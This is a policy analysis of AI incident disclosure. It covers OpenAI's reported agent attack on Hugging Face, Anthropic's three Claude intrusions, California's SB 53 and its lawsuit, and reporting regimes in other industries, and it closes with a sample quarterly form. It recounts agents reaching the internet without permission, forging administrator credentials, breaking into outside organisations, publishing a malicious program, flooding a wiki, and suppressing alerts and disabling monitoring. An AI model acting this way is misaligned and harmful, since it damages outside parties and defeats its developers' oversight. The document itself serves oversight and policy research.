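The full account came out on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of the technical report, starts its timeline on 12 May, two months before the attack. OpenAI admitted that in late May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission, but that the leaders who handled a related security problem in July didn't understand what the agents were doing. It also admitted that its best monitors weren't running on these tests, and estimated that they would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

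This is far more than California would have asked for, since SB 53's incident form requires only a "short and plain statement" of what happened and a few basic facts.

OpenAI and the state still disagree about how OpenAI learned of the activity. In July, OpenAI wrote that its own security team had discovered it. In its August account, OpenAI wrote that an alert on 19 July led investigators to connect the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and that it then notified Hugging Face. But according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

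SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from the date a developer discovers an incident. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, a report would have been due on 4 August. If the 15 days had started when staff saw the unauthorised internet access in late May, the deadline would have passed weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began. SB 53's form includes the date of the incident but not the date of discovery, so officials couldn't tell from the form alone whether a report was on time.

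### What one disclosure led to

Anthropic began searching its own test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and found three incidents within a day. On 27 July it told its testing partner and two of the three affected organisations, but couldn't reach the third. It published an account on 30 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two organisations it reached hadn't noticed the intrusions. If Anthropic hadn't searched its records, or hadn't published what it found, the public might never have heard of the incidents.

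Anthropic's response to OpenAI's report is the best evidence from 2026 in favour of voluntary disclosure. Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing and encouraged other developers to search their records too. It had a reputation to protect, and after OpenAI's announcement anyone could ask whether OpenAI's rivals had the same problem. This fits the theory that silence becomes more damaging to a company once others disclose, although a single case can't establish it.

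But the earliest intrusion dated from April, and the evidence had been in the test records for about three months. Members of Congress raised the delay in a follow-up letter to Anthropic, published by Rep. Casar's office. They complained that the company had been unwilling to give them information they requested, and asked whether it would publish a report as detailed as OpenAI's, with a complete timeline and METR's full findings. So how much the public learns about similar incidents depends on which company had them.

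OpenAI's openness also had limits. On 4 September, nine days after OpenAI's long report, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it hadn't publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The August report had described agents leaving messages for each other on outside services, but only in general terms and with a made-up example.

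OpenAI then wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. It published a disclosure framework on 16 September and promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that OpenAI and other developers have disclosed a series of further breakouts since July, often weeks or months after they happened and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

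The framework may have helped bring problems to light. In October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, which a company would be unlikely to publicize by choice. California's lawyers then cited that report against OpenAI, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Other developers may conclude that it's safer to publish less.

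### Did SB 53 require a report?

SB 53 requires developers to report incidents only for models above its compute threshold, and some of the models involved may not have passed it. Even for models above the threshold, developers only have to report events that fit one of four descriptions.

| What the law describes | OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | The three Claude intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a frontier model's weights that causes death or injury | No reported injury | No reported injury |
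| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | Reported harm far below the law's scale | Reported harm far below the law's scale |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury | No reported injury |
| Deceiving the developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable | Poor fit, since Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to escape |

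According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), the definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The evasion has to create a risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. OpenAI's agents did evade control, but nobody has reported harm close to that scale.

The deception part of the law's definition is the closest match. It covers the use of deceptive techniques to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, according to a summary by the law firm Goodwin (2025). OpenAI's agents forged administrator credentials on OpenAI's own network, which a court could see as deceiving the company. The law excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking, not deception. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" about losing control of AI.

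OpenAI could reply that exploiting a software flaw isn't the same as deceiving a developer, and that agents trying to cheat on a test don't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI made the second argument harder to defend when it called the attack a warning to the world. No court has decided the question.

Critics mostly treat the question of legal coverage as settled. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) in September that the transparency laws passed in the US so far wouldn't cover these events. CalMatters describes the law as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that materialise. That summary omits deception, the only part of the definition under which OpenAI might have had to file a report.

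If OpenAI did file an incident report with California, the public wouldn't know, because these reports are confidential. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could share such reports with each other through a platform that financial regulators already use. Officials would then know more, but the public still wouldn't see the reports.

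Without a condition added in late amendments, California's law would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack as a loss of control if its models were above the compute threshold. A press release on the California State Senate's website, from the bill's author, Scott Wiener, had listed "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" among the incidents that companies would have to report. The amendments then narrowed the categories for stolen weights and lost control to cases that resulted in death or bodily injury, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online explainer.

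California wouldn't necessarily have learned about the attack any sooner, because the deadline would have been 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI told the public. The wider definition would have mattered more for incidents that a company preferred to keep quiet. It might have covered the wiki posts, for example, depending on what counts as losing control.

EU officials say they heard about both companies' incidents before the public did, but outsiders can't compare what the companies told the officials with the public accounts.

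### What release reports and fixed-cycle reports would have added

Release reports couldn't have revealed the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never intended to release it. One of the three Claude models was also an internal research model. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute argued, in comments quoted by Common Dreams, that governments can't rely solely on tests just before a commercial release or on companies volunteering useful information. He said governments need to see what companies are building and what their most advanced systems are doing.

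SB 53's regular summaries of internal-use risks are meant to give officials some of that information. On a calendar-quarter schedule, OpenAI would have sent one around the end of June, after its staff first saw agents reaching the internet and before the attack on Hugging Face. That summary could have warned officials early, but whoever wrote it might not have known how significant the sightings were, since the leaders handling OpenAI's security problem a few days later didn't know. The summaries are confidential, so outsiders can't check.

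A nil return wouldn't have exposed Anthropic's April incident. If the law had required a statement in early July covering the previous three months, Anthropic could have honestly but wrongly declared that it had no incidents. The mistaken declaration would still have been useful later, because a published correction would have shown how much the company's monitoring had missed. For the declaration to be correct, the law would have had to require Anthropic to search its test records before signing. Anthropic found all three incidents within a day of starting to look, so in this case the search wouldn't have delayed the report much.

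### Where the figure of 80 came from

According to the state's complaint, OpenAI "recently admitted" to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its autonomous agents over 80 times during testing. The complaint's introduction doesn't define losing control, give the period covered, or state how many tests OpenAI ran.

Officials' description of the incidents changed as they repeated the number. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. His office's announcement used the phrase "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. A company can lose control of an agent that never leaves its own network, but "cyber incident" sounds like an attack on someone. IBTimes UK's *California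 Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* rightly warns that these are cases the company reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

OpenAI was probably counting events rather than agents. Hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, so that attack alone would have pushed a count of agents far above 80.

Anthropic's public count is much clearer.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
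|---|---|---|
| Count | Over 80 | 3 |
| What it counts | Times the company lost control of agents | Incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation |
| Where the company looked | "Testing" | Cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have reached the internet |
| Number of tests | Not stated | 141,006 |
| Source | A statement to the attorney general | A voluntary public report |

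OpenAI's total is 27 times Anthropic's, but the totals are not a fair comparison of the companies' records. Anthropic counted only intrusions into outside organisations, while OpenAI's total may include events that harmed nobody. Anthropic also looked at only one kind of test. It found about one incident per 47,000 tests. OpenAI would have the same rate if it had run about 3.8 million tests, but it hasn't said how many it ran.

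Even Anthropic's total depends on what is counted. Its three incidents involved six test runs, because four runs attacked the same organisation. In another incident, 15 outside computers downloaded and ran a malicious program that Claude had published, so counting affected computers would give a much higher total. Any such comparison is also limited because a company can count only what it monitors.

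NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Meta has also said its AI systems broke into places they shouldn't have, but it gives no total. METR's public list of agent incidents has 44 cases in total, about half the number OpenAI reported for itself. According to NPR, OpenAI's figure is higher than both the number it had disclosed publicly and the number outside researchers had found. Most of what a company knows about such events may therefore never reach a public database.

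The attorney general got the number through an investigation, not through SB 53's reporting system. His office subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The state alleges that OpenAI provided public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, but refused to give details about the full set of incidents. If that is accurate, California has a total without the details needed to interpret it, and the public has a detailed account of one attack and much less information about the rest.

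The suit relies on California's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, not on SB 53's incident-reporting duty. It seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, court orders, and any profits OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct. The attorney general may have chosen these claims for reasons unrelated to SB 53's scope, so the suit doesn't prove that the law was too narrow. But the state had to investigate and sue to publish a number that had not become public under any of its reporting rules.

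### OpenAI's reply and its proposal for the law

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI developer had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports, the new disclosure framework and stronger safeguards, and said OpenAI had cooperated with the attorney general and would continue to.

Pusateri is right that other developers have had similar incidents, and few companies have published as much about a failure as OpenAI did in August. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, so OpenAI may not remain the only target. But Pusateri's reply doesn't address the complaint that OpenAI withheld details of its other incidents. No court has tested either side's account, and the state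 has an interest in making the company's answers look inadequate.

In August, OpenAI had already asked California to strengthen SB 53. It proposed that developers monitor frontier models during training and testing for "potential serious incidents", according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would address the monitoring gap that OpenAI admitted the same month, and would apply whether or not anyone was hurt.

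OpenAI's definition of a serious incident is still fairly narrow, because the conduct must be capable of both bypassing another organisation's security controls and compromising its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack fits, and so does the Claude incident in which the models reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. The wiki posts might not fit if the agents wrote only on pages that anyone could edit. The passage Engadget quotes calls for companies to watch for serious incidents, but doesn't mention telling the state or the public when they find one.

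## What happened in other industries when reporting became compulsory?

Legal requirements got companies in other industries to file reports, but didn't by themselves make the figures comparable or complete. California made companies that test automated cars count how often drivers had to take over, then dropped the requirement in 2026 because the count revealed little about safety. A federal order has produced better data on crashes, but researchers can calculate a crash rate for only one company, because no other company publishes how far its driverless cars travel.

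There is no record yet of how compulsory reporting affects AI developers, because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and the incident reports it requires are confidential. Reporting on corporate carbon emissions, automated driving, online platforms and workplace injuries provides some evidence, but only the emissions studies measure what changed when a law took effect.

### Carbon emissions: what companies left out by choice

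Most companies that calculate their emissions follow the GHG Protocol, a voluntary standard that divides emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers what a company emits itself, and scope 2 covers emissions from producing the energy it buys. Scope 3 has 15 categories and covers all other emissions in the company's value chain, from making the parts it buys to powering the products it sells.

Klaaßen and Stoll (2021), in *Harmonizing corporate carbon footprints*, checked the carbon emissions reported by 56 large technology companies. These totalled 360 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. After filling the gaps, the researchers estimated 751 million tonnes, so the reports had left out about half.

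To find gaps in companies' emissions data, the researchers compared each company's own reports with its answers to a voluntary questionnaire from CDP, an organisation that collects environmental data. They also checked whether each figure covered its whole category, since some companies counted only certain kinds of business travel, for example, and they looked for categories left blank. They filled incomplete and blank categories with the median emissions of similar companies, scaled to the company's size.

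| Gap | Software and services (22 companies) | Hardware (34 companies) |
|---|---|---|
| Company gave CDP a higher figure than it published | 15 companies, adding 60% to reported emissions | 13 companies, adding 31% |
| Figure covered only part of a category | 11 companies, adding 19% | 22 companies, adding 24% |
| Category left blank | 18 companies, adding 20% | 29 companies, adding 55% |
| Total added | 99% | 110% |

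Software companies had therefore already calculated most of the emissions missing from their own reports and given the figures to CDP. CDP shares the full answers only with investors who sign up, and it publishes each company's score without the emissions behind it. A company could earn a good public score and still publish a much lower total in its own report than it gave CDP.

CDP's questionnaire already used the same 15 emissions categories for every company, but each company decided which ones were relevant to it. The 56 companies left 282 categories blank, and 43% of the companies gave no figure for the use of their products, one of the largest sources of emissions. Following the Global Reporting Initiative's voluntary standards didn't reliably make disclosures more complete. Software companies that followed them left out more than those that didn't, while hardware companies that followed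 them left out less.

Two of Klaaßen and Stoll's choices push up the estimate of 751 million tonnes. They counted a blank category as an omission unless the company stated that it had no such emissions, even if the company called them insignificant. They also raised incomplete figures to match similar companies but never lowered them. But they could study only companies that had answered CDP. Fewer than half of the eligible software companies had done so, and the others may have been less open.

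The gaps also varied so widely that no single correction factor would make the published totals comparable. In the median case, a company's emissions total quadrupled after correction, and in one case it rose 185-fold, but for Microsoft, Google and Apple the gap was below 20%.

### Carbon emissions: what the laws changed

In 2013 the UK began requiring listed companies incorporated there to publish their emissions in their annual financial reports. Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, compared the change in these companies' emissions with the change at other European companies that the law didn't cover. They estimated that the law reduced emissions by about 8%.

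The direction of that result is more certain than its size. In an earlier version of the paper, Downar and colleagues estimated a reduction of 14–18%, depending on how they set up the comparison. *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) estimated a reduction of about 16% for the same law.

Much of the underlying information was already public. Downar and colleagues explain that companies had to report emissions from each power plant, steel mill or other site in the EU's emissions trading system to a public register. The 2013 law also required companies to publish a company-wide total in a document their investors were likely to read. The effect may therefore have come from combining the figures and making them prominent.

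In the United States, thousands of industrial sites have to measure and report their greenhouse gas emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency. Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, found that sites cut their emissions by 7.9% after the data became public. Operators seem to have compared their figures with those of similar sites, and worry about future laws appears to have given them a reason to improve. Measuring emissions without public disclosure doesn't seem to have reduced them.

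That last finding matters for AI because California keeps incident reports and summaries of internal use confidential. Officials can still act on them, but developers can't use them to compare themselves with their rivals. If AI companies respond to reporting as industrial sites did, confidential reports will put less pressure on them to improve than public ones would.

Researchers can also add up the US data, because each site reports in the same units for the same year. EDGI's *Trends and Accountability in EPA Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Data* (2026) grouped sites by parent company and found that ten owners accounted for 23.3% of the direct emissions that sites reported for 2023, and ten owners accounted for 53.2% of the emissions reported by suppliers, such as fuel companies. Adding direct and supplier emissions would double-count some emissions, because a power plant may burn fuel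 that its supplier has already reported.

Voluntary reports have also become more useful for estimating total emissions. *An audit of corporate decarbonisation ambition against low carbon futures* found that companies' published scope 1 figures now cover about a quarter of global emissions, and that nearly twice as many companies report through CDP as in 2020. But the figures are still hard to add up and compare because there is no standard framework. A company's reported emissions can also fall without any reduction in pollution if it sells a factory or changes its calculation method.

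None of these studies shows that a legal duty would have closed the gap Klaaßen and Stoll found. The UK and US studies measured how much companies emitted, not how much they left out of their reports, and the laws covered the emissions that are easiest to measure. Klaaßen and Stoll assumed that scope 1 and 2 figures were complete, so their whole gap is in scope 3, which the UK law of 2013 didn't require companies to report.

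### California's count of driver takeovers

Since 2014, California has required companies that test automated cars on public roads to report each year how far they drove and how often the automation "disengaged". Under the California Code of Regulations, a disengagement happened when the technology failed or when safety required the test driver to take over immediately. Every company with a testing permit had to send the Department of Motor Vehicles a report by 1 January covering the year to 30 November.

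The reporting requirement did get companies to file. The California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* states that every required report for 2024 arrived by the deadline. In an earlier year, the DMV suspended one company's testing permit for not filing, according to the trade publication CollisionWeek. A company can't test on public roads without a permit, so suspension may be a stronger threat than a fine.

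The California DMV's autonomous vehicle reports had fixed dates and a measure of exposure, which SB 53's incident form lacks. But the DMV warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies."

People compared the disengagement figures anyway. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, criticised the robotaxi developer Nuro for recording 244 disengagements in 157,561 miles in 2025, after 103 in 210,544 miles the year before. Nuro's rate had roughly tripled, from one every 2,044 miles to one every 646. Its cars may have got worse, but the company may also have moved to harder streets or told its drivers to take over sooner. A company could improve its rate by testing on empty roads. It could also train its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make testing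 more dangerous.

The definition also left room for disagreement. It covered failures and takeovers that safety required, but the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for its new rules described the old duty as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. If companies also read the rule in these two ways, their counts measured different things.

The reports also covered a smaller share of a company's driving as its commercial service grew, because companies didn't have to report disengagements in that service. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported about 3.3 million test miles in California for 2025. But Waymo says it had driven a total of nearly 150 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area by June 2026.

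The DMV concluded that the count "did not provide meaningful safety insights". In April 2026 it adopted rules requiring companies to report system failures, stranded vehicles, hard braking and miles driven, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The February proposal set numerical thresholds for hard braking, such as slowing at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. Companies can apply these thresholds to sensor data without judging whether safety required the driver to act.

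Companies had pressed for a narrower measure than disengagements, partly because they considered the old one burdensome. That is some reason for caution about the new measure, since companies still judge whether a takeover followed a system failure. But the old count's main fault was real, and the state took 12 years to replace it.

### Federal crash reports without mileage

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) took a different approach in 2021, when it ordered named companies to report crashes.

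| | California's disengagement reports | The federal crash order |
|---|---|---|
| What companies count | Takeovers by test drivers | Crashes that meet set criteria |
| When they report | Once a year | Within five days for serious crashes, monthly for others |
| Miles driven | Required for testing | Not required |
| If nothing happened | Yearly report still due | Monthly report due until June 2025, none since |
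| Who can read the reports | The public | The public, with some redactions |

NHTSA explains in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it chose a broad, objective definition of a crash so that companies wouldn't have to make subjective decisions about what to report. Any physical impact that allegedly causes damage or injury counts as a crash, but companies have to report only crashes above certain levels of severity. They must report a serious crash within five days of hearing about it, even if they haven't verified it.

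The standard form has made the data much easier to use. NHTSA publishes the reports monthly and gives related ones a shared incident number, so researchers can often tell when two describe the same crash. The agency estimates that a report takes about two hours on average to fill in, and that about 110 companies will spend a total of 19,208 hours a year on the whole scheme, or about 175 hours each.

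But the numbers still can't be used to rank companies. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars send back detailed data may report more crashes simply because it learns of more. This problem is worst for driver-assistance systems in privately owned cars, where the manufacturer may not learn of a crash unless the owner reports it. Companies also don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel.

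In 2026 NHTSA declined requests to add mileage to its reporting order. It described the order as an early-warning system for finding defects and argued that mileage would change its focus and add to the burden. A single alarming crash can be enough to start a defect investigation, and the agency can ask for mileage then. The decision is harder to defend if the goal is to compare the safety of different companies' cars.

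In June 2025, NHTSA also stopped requiring companies to file a monthly report when they had no crashes. With about 110 companies, these reports had come to at most about 1,300 short forms a year. When a company files nothing, it is now as hard to know why as it is under SB 53.

### What one company's mileage made possible

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, tried to compare automated cars with human drivers using the federal reports from 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicate records and then discard about a quarter of the reported crashes, for example because the automation was off or no real crash had happened.

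That left 736 crashes, including minor scrapes that a human driver would never report. The researchers judged that a person would typically have reported only 159 of them, or 22%, to the police.

| Company | Crashes a person would report | Driverless miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 89, of which 64 had no human driver | About 50 million |
| Cruise | 50 | Not published |
| Zoox | 10 | Not published |
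| Others | 10 | Not published |

Waymo had the most crashes of the companies, but its rate was about 1.3 per million driverless miles, 68% below the rate for human drivers in the same places. These data don't show whether Cruise or Zoox had a higher or lower rate. California's reports don't fill the gap, because they leave out commercial driving and driving in other states.

Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage and matches it to its compulsory crash reports, so others can check its calculations. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It calculates that they have 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers.

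Part of that difference comes from Waymo raising the human rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. IIHS used different methods and found 81% fewer injury crashes, but it isn't entirely independent of Waymo, whose site quotes IIHS's chief research officer under the heading of research partners.

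Readers can calculate Waymo's crash rate because the law requires it to report crashes and it voluntarily publishes its mileage. Without the legal duty, they would have to trust Waymo to count its own crashes. Only Waymo provides both figures, so its good results can't represent the industry, and the theory of voluntary disclosure gives readers a reason to wonder whether companies that don't publish their mileage have worse results.

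### What checking found in the crash reports

Companies have filed incomplete crash reports even when reporting was compulsory. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet, and two of the company's reports on the crash left this out, according to NHTSA. Someone counting crashes from these reports would have counted this one correctly but missed the most important fact about it. Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. It also reviewed its earlier reports and corrected four, according to the NHTSA consent order.

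Reports can also come late. In 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla after finding numerous reports submitted several months or more after the crashes, according to its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). The delay doesn't prove a violation, because the five-day deadline runs from when the company hears about a crash. But officials could spot the pattern because they had the dates of each crash and report.

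NHTSA compares the reports with police records, news stories and complaints from drivers. It rejected proposals for independent verification of every report, arguing that this would delay urgent information. That is a good reason not to hold up the first report, but it doesn't rule out checking a sample afterwards.

Public access provides another check, though a limited one. In *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Consumer Reports objects that companies can ask to redact the description of a crash, which researchers may need to understand how it happened.

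### Online platforms: from a voluntary code to set templates

The EU's rules for online platforms, much like its rules for AI, began with a voluntary code. In 2018, Google, Facebook, Twitter and others signed a Code of Practice on Disinformation and agreed to report on how they carried it out. In September 2020 the European Commission concluded that the signatories had applied the code unevenly across platforms and countries and lacked shared definitions, and that the code itself had gaps. Under a stricter version in 2022, signatories agreed to report more figures by country. Because the code was still voluntary, Twitter was free to leave it the next year, and did.

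The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to publish reports on content moderation every six months. The first reports appeared in 2023, but companies designed their own formats. Since July 2025, platforms have had to collect data for common templates with the same categories and reporting periods. The first reports in this format were due in early 2026, so the templates are too new to show a trend over several years.

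The templates let readers compare how many posts each platform removed for the same reason in the same six months. They can't show which platform is safer. A platform that removes five times as many scam posts per user may have five times as many scams, or it may be better at finding them. AI developers' counts of blocked agent actions have the same problem.

The act also requires an independent audit of these platforms every year. The platforms pay for their own audits, but the auditors can examine internal systems that readers of a public report can't see.

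### Workplace injuries: a complete form and an incomplete count

US rules on workplace injuries include much of what the AI laws lack. Most employers with more than ten employees have to record injuries and illnesses on standard forms. They must list the number of cases and the total hours employees worked in a yearly summary. A company executive must certify the summary, and the employer must post it at the workplace even if it lists no cases.

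Because the form includes hours worked, anyone can calculate a rate. The standard rate is the number of cases divided by the hours worked, multiplied by 200,000, which is the number of hours 100 full-time employees work in a year. A factory with 6 injuries in 400,000 hours has a rate of 3 per 100 full-time employees.

Injury counts can still be far too low when employers must report on a standard form. Rosenman and colleagues (2006) compared the injuries and illnesses that Michigan employers reported to the national survey from 1999 to 2001 with other records, such as workers' compensation claims. They estimated that the survey missed between 61% and 68% of cases. Some were missed because the survey excluded groups such as the self-employed. In other cases, an employee may not have reported an injury, or an employer may have decided that it didn't count. The figures are old and cover only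 one state.

The higher estimate came from capture-recapture, which uses two incomplete lists to estimate how many cases are on neither. Suppose one list has 60 injuries, another has 50, and 30 appear on both. The second list contains half of the first list's cases, so if the lists are independent, it probably contains half of all cases. The total is then about 100, and 80 of those are on at least one list. If serious injuries are more likely to appear on both lists, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

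### How much of this applies to AI developers?

Automated driving is the closest match. The product is software that acts with little supervision and changes through updates, and the companies' own systems record what it does. AI developers run their agents on computers they can monitor, so reporting hours of agent use should be at least as easy for them as reporting miles is for a robotaxi company. Hours are a cruder measure than miles, though, because an agent that spends an hour editing text has far fewer chances to do harm than one that spends an hour with access to a company's servers.

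The emissions studies apply less directly. Tomar could compare thousands of sites, and the UK studies had a group of companies that the law didn't cover. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, and the same laws cover most of them, so researchers are unlikely to get an equally clear estimate of the effects of AI reporting laws. A tonne of carbon dioxide is also the same quantity every year, whereas developers replace their safety tests when the tests become too easy for new models. Training compute and energy use are the AI figures most like emissions, because their units stay the same.

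Frequent new models make incident rates less precise. Suppose a developer's agents cause 4 harmful events in 10 million hours before the company replaces the model. The observed rate is 0.4 per million hours, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 1.0. Waymo could combine data from tens of millions of miles over several years. An AI developer could combine data from several models to narrow the range, but the combined rate might then hide a dangerous new model among safer old ones.

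Developers' reports will also be harder to check against other records than crash reports are. A crash often leaves a damaged car, a police report or an injured person who complains, but two of the organisations that Claude models broke into hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them. If victims and developers both tend to miss the intrusions that are hardest to detect, capture-recapture would underestimate the total even if officials had lists from both groups. Officials would need access to developers' logs to find the rest, much as auditors of online platforms need access to internal systems.

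The platforms' experience suggests that a common format can follow a legal duty within a few years, but California kept its disengagement reports for 12 years before replacing them. Frontier models change too quickly for a form to stay fixed that long. Frequent changes, however, make reports harder to compare over time. NHTSA amended its crash order in 2021, 2023 and 2025, and the last amendment added a minimum of $1,000 in damage for some minor crashes, so fewer reports after that date don't necessarily mean fewer crashes.

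## What should a compulsory report ask for, and what limits it?

A compulsory report would be most useful if every large developer had to give the same few figures each quarter, including hours of agent use, even when a figure is zero. Researchers have already designed most parts of such a report. The harder questions are how much the public should see, which companies should have to report, whether US courts would allow the requirement, and who would check the answers.

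### Three designs

The 2024 proposal by Kolt and colleagues sorts information by who should receive it. Developers would tell only governments how they train their models and how people use them. They would share test results, incidents, near misses and safeguards more widely, with other developers and independent experts in fields such as biosecurity. A developer would see its rivals' safety information only if it supplied its own, which would give companies a reason to join even without a law. The proposal lists about 25 kinds of cyber and biological information to report, but mostly without units, and it doesn't specify whether a date or a new capability should trigger a report.

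Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, focus on the report's format. They studied the reports that internet companies publish on matters such as government demands to remove content. Google published its first in 2010, and 88 technology companies had published one by 2021. In these reports, companies put their information in one place, organise it under fixed headings and, at best, explain it. But each company chooses what to include and how to measure it, and often doesn't explain its calculations.

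The third fault also affects AI developers. Google compared its Gemini model with GPT-4 on a well-known test of general knowledge. Gemini's score came from a prompt with 32 worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, while GPT-4's came from a standard prompt with five examples. A form with space only for the test score would have collected two figures that measure different things.

Bommasani and colleagues would have every developer report on the same 100 items, taken from the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, and explain its methods. A company that withheld an item would leave the heading in place and, where possible, give its reason. The researchers compared their list with six government policies that were in force, agreed or proposed by February 2024. The EU's AI Act matched 30 items, President Biden's executive order matched five, and 57 appeared in none of the six. The researchers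 chose the list themselves, so a low match doesn't prove that a policy requires the wrong disclosures. A hundred items would also be too many for a quarterly form, since many, such as the sources of training data, change only when a company trains a new model.

The newest of the three designs covers internal deployment, the subject outsiders know least about. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes 15 questions about models that do sensitive work inside a company, such as AI research, writing training code or testing other models. The questions also cover public models that do such work, because a model can be risky inside a company whether or not customers can use it too.

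| Subject | Questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 4 | Scores on tests of AI research skill, share of internal computing that goes to these models |
| Use | 3 | Kinds of task, how long models work without human steering, share of changes to training code that an expert reviews |
| Safeguards | 3 | Monitoring systems, attempts to defeat them |
| Governance | 5 | Banned uses, who has access |

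Some of these questions should specify a unit. A company could report the share of internal computing in arithmetic operations, hours of chip time or tokens, and the result can vary greatly depending on which it uses. Suppose a company's staff generate 30 billion tokens with a large internal model and 70 billion with a small public one, and each token from the large model takes ten times as many operations. The internal model's share is 30% in tokens but 81% in operations.

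Charnock and colleagues recognise that 15 questions may be too many and pick out four as the most useful for the least burden. Three of the four call for written descriptions of which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones, and which safeguards it uses. Only the fourth, on expert review of changes to the training code, would give a number. The OECD's first form had the same weakness of relying mostly on written descriptions, and its answers were hard to compare.

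Under one proposal, companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changes significantly. Early reports would give officials more current information, but if each early report restarts the 90-day period, companies will soon be reporting on different periods. Officials could avoid this by keeping the quarterly dates fixed and requiring an extra notice after a significant change.

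### A specimen quarterly form

The form below is an illustration, not any government's proposal. Every company would report on each calendar quarter within 30 days of its end.

| Field | Unit | Period | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Models in use, public and internal | Number, with each model's training compute in operations | Last day of the quarter | Regulator; the public sees the number and a range for compute |
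| 2. Agent use | Hours, with internal and customer use separate | Whole quarter | Regulator; the public sees rounded figures |
| 3. Agent use that monitors covered | Percentage of hours | Whole quarter | Regulator and public |
| 4. Events in which an agent entered an outside system without permission or otherwise harmed outsiders | Number, including zero, with the date each one happened | Events discovered in the quarter | Regulator and public; details to the regulator only |
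| 5. Attempts at such events that monitors stopped | Number, including zero | Whole quarter | Regulator and public |
| 6. Random check of agent logs | Sessions checked and violations found | Whole quarter | Regulator |
| 7. Changes to training code that a human expert reviewed | Percentage of changes | Whole quarter | Regulator and public |
| 8. Computing used to automate AI research | Operations, and percentage of all the company's computing | Whole quarter | Regulator; the public sees a range |
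| 9. Longest time an internal agent worked without human steering | Hours | Whole quarter | Regulator |
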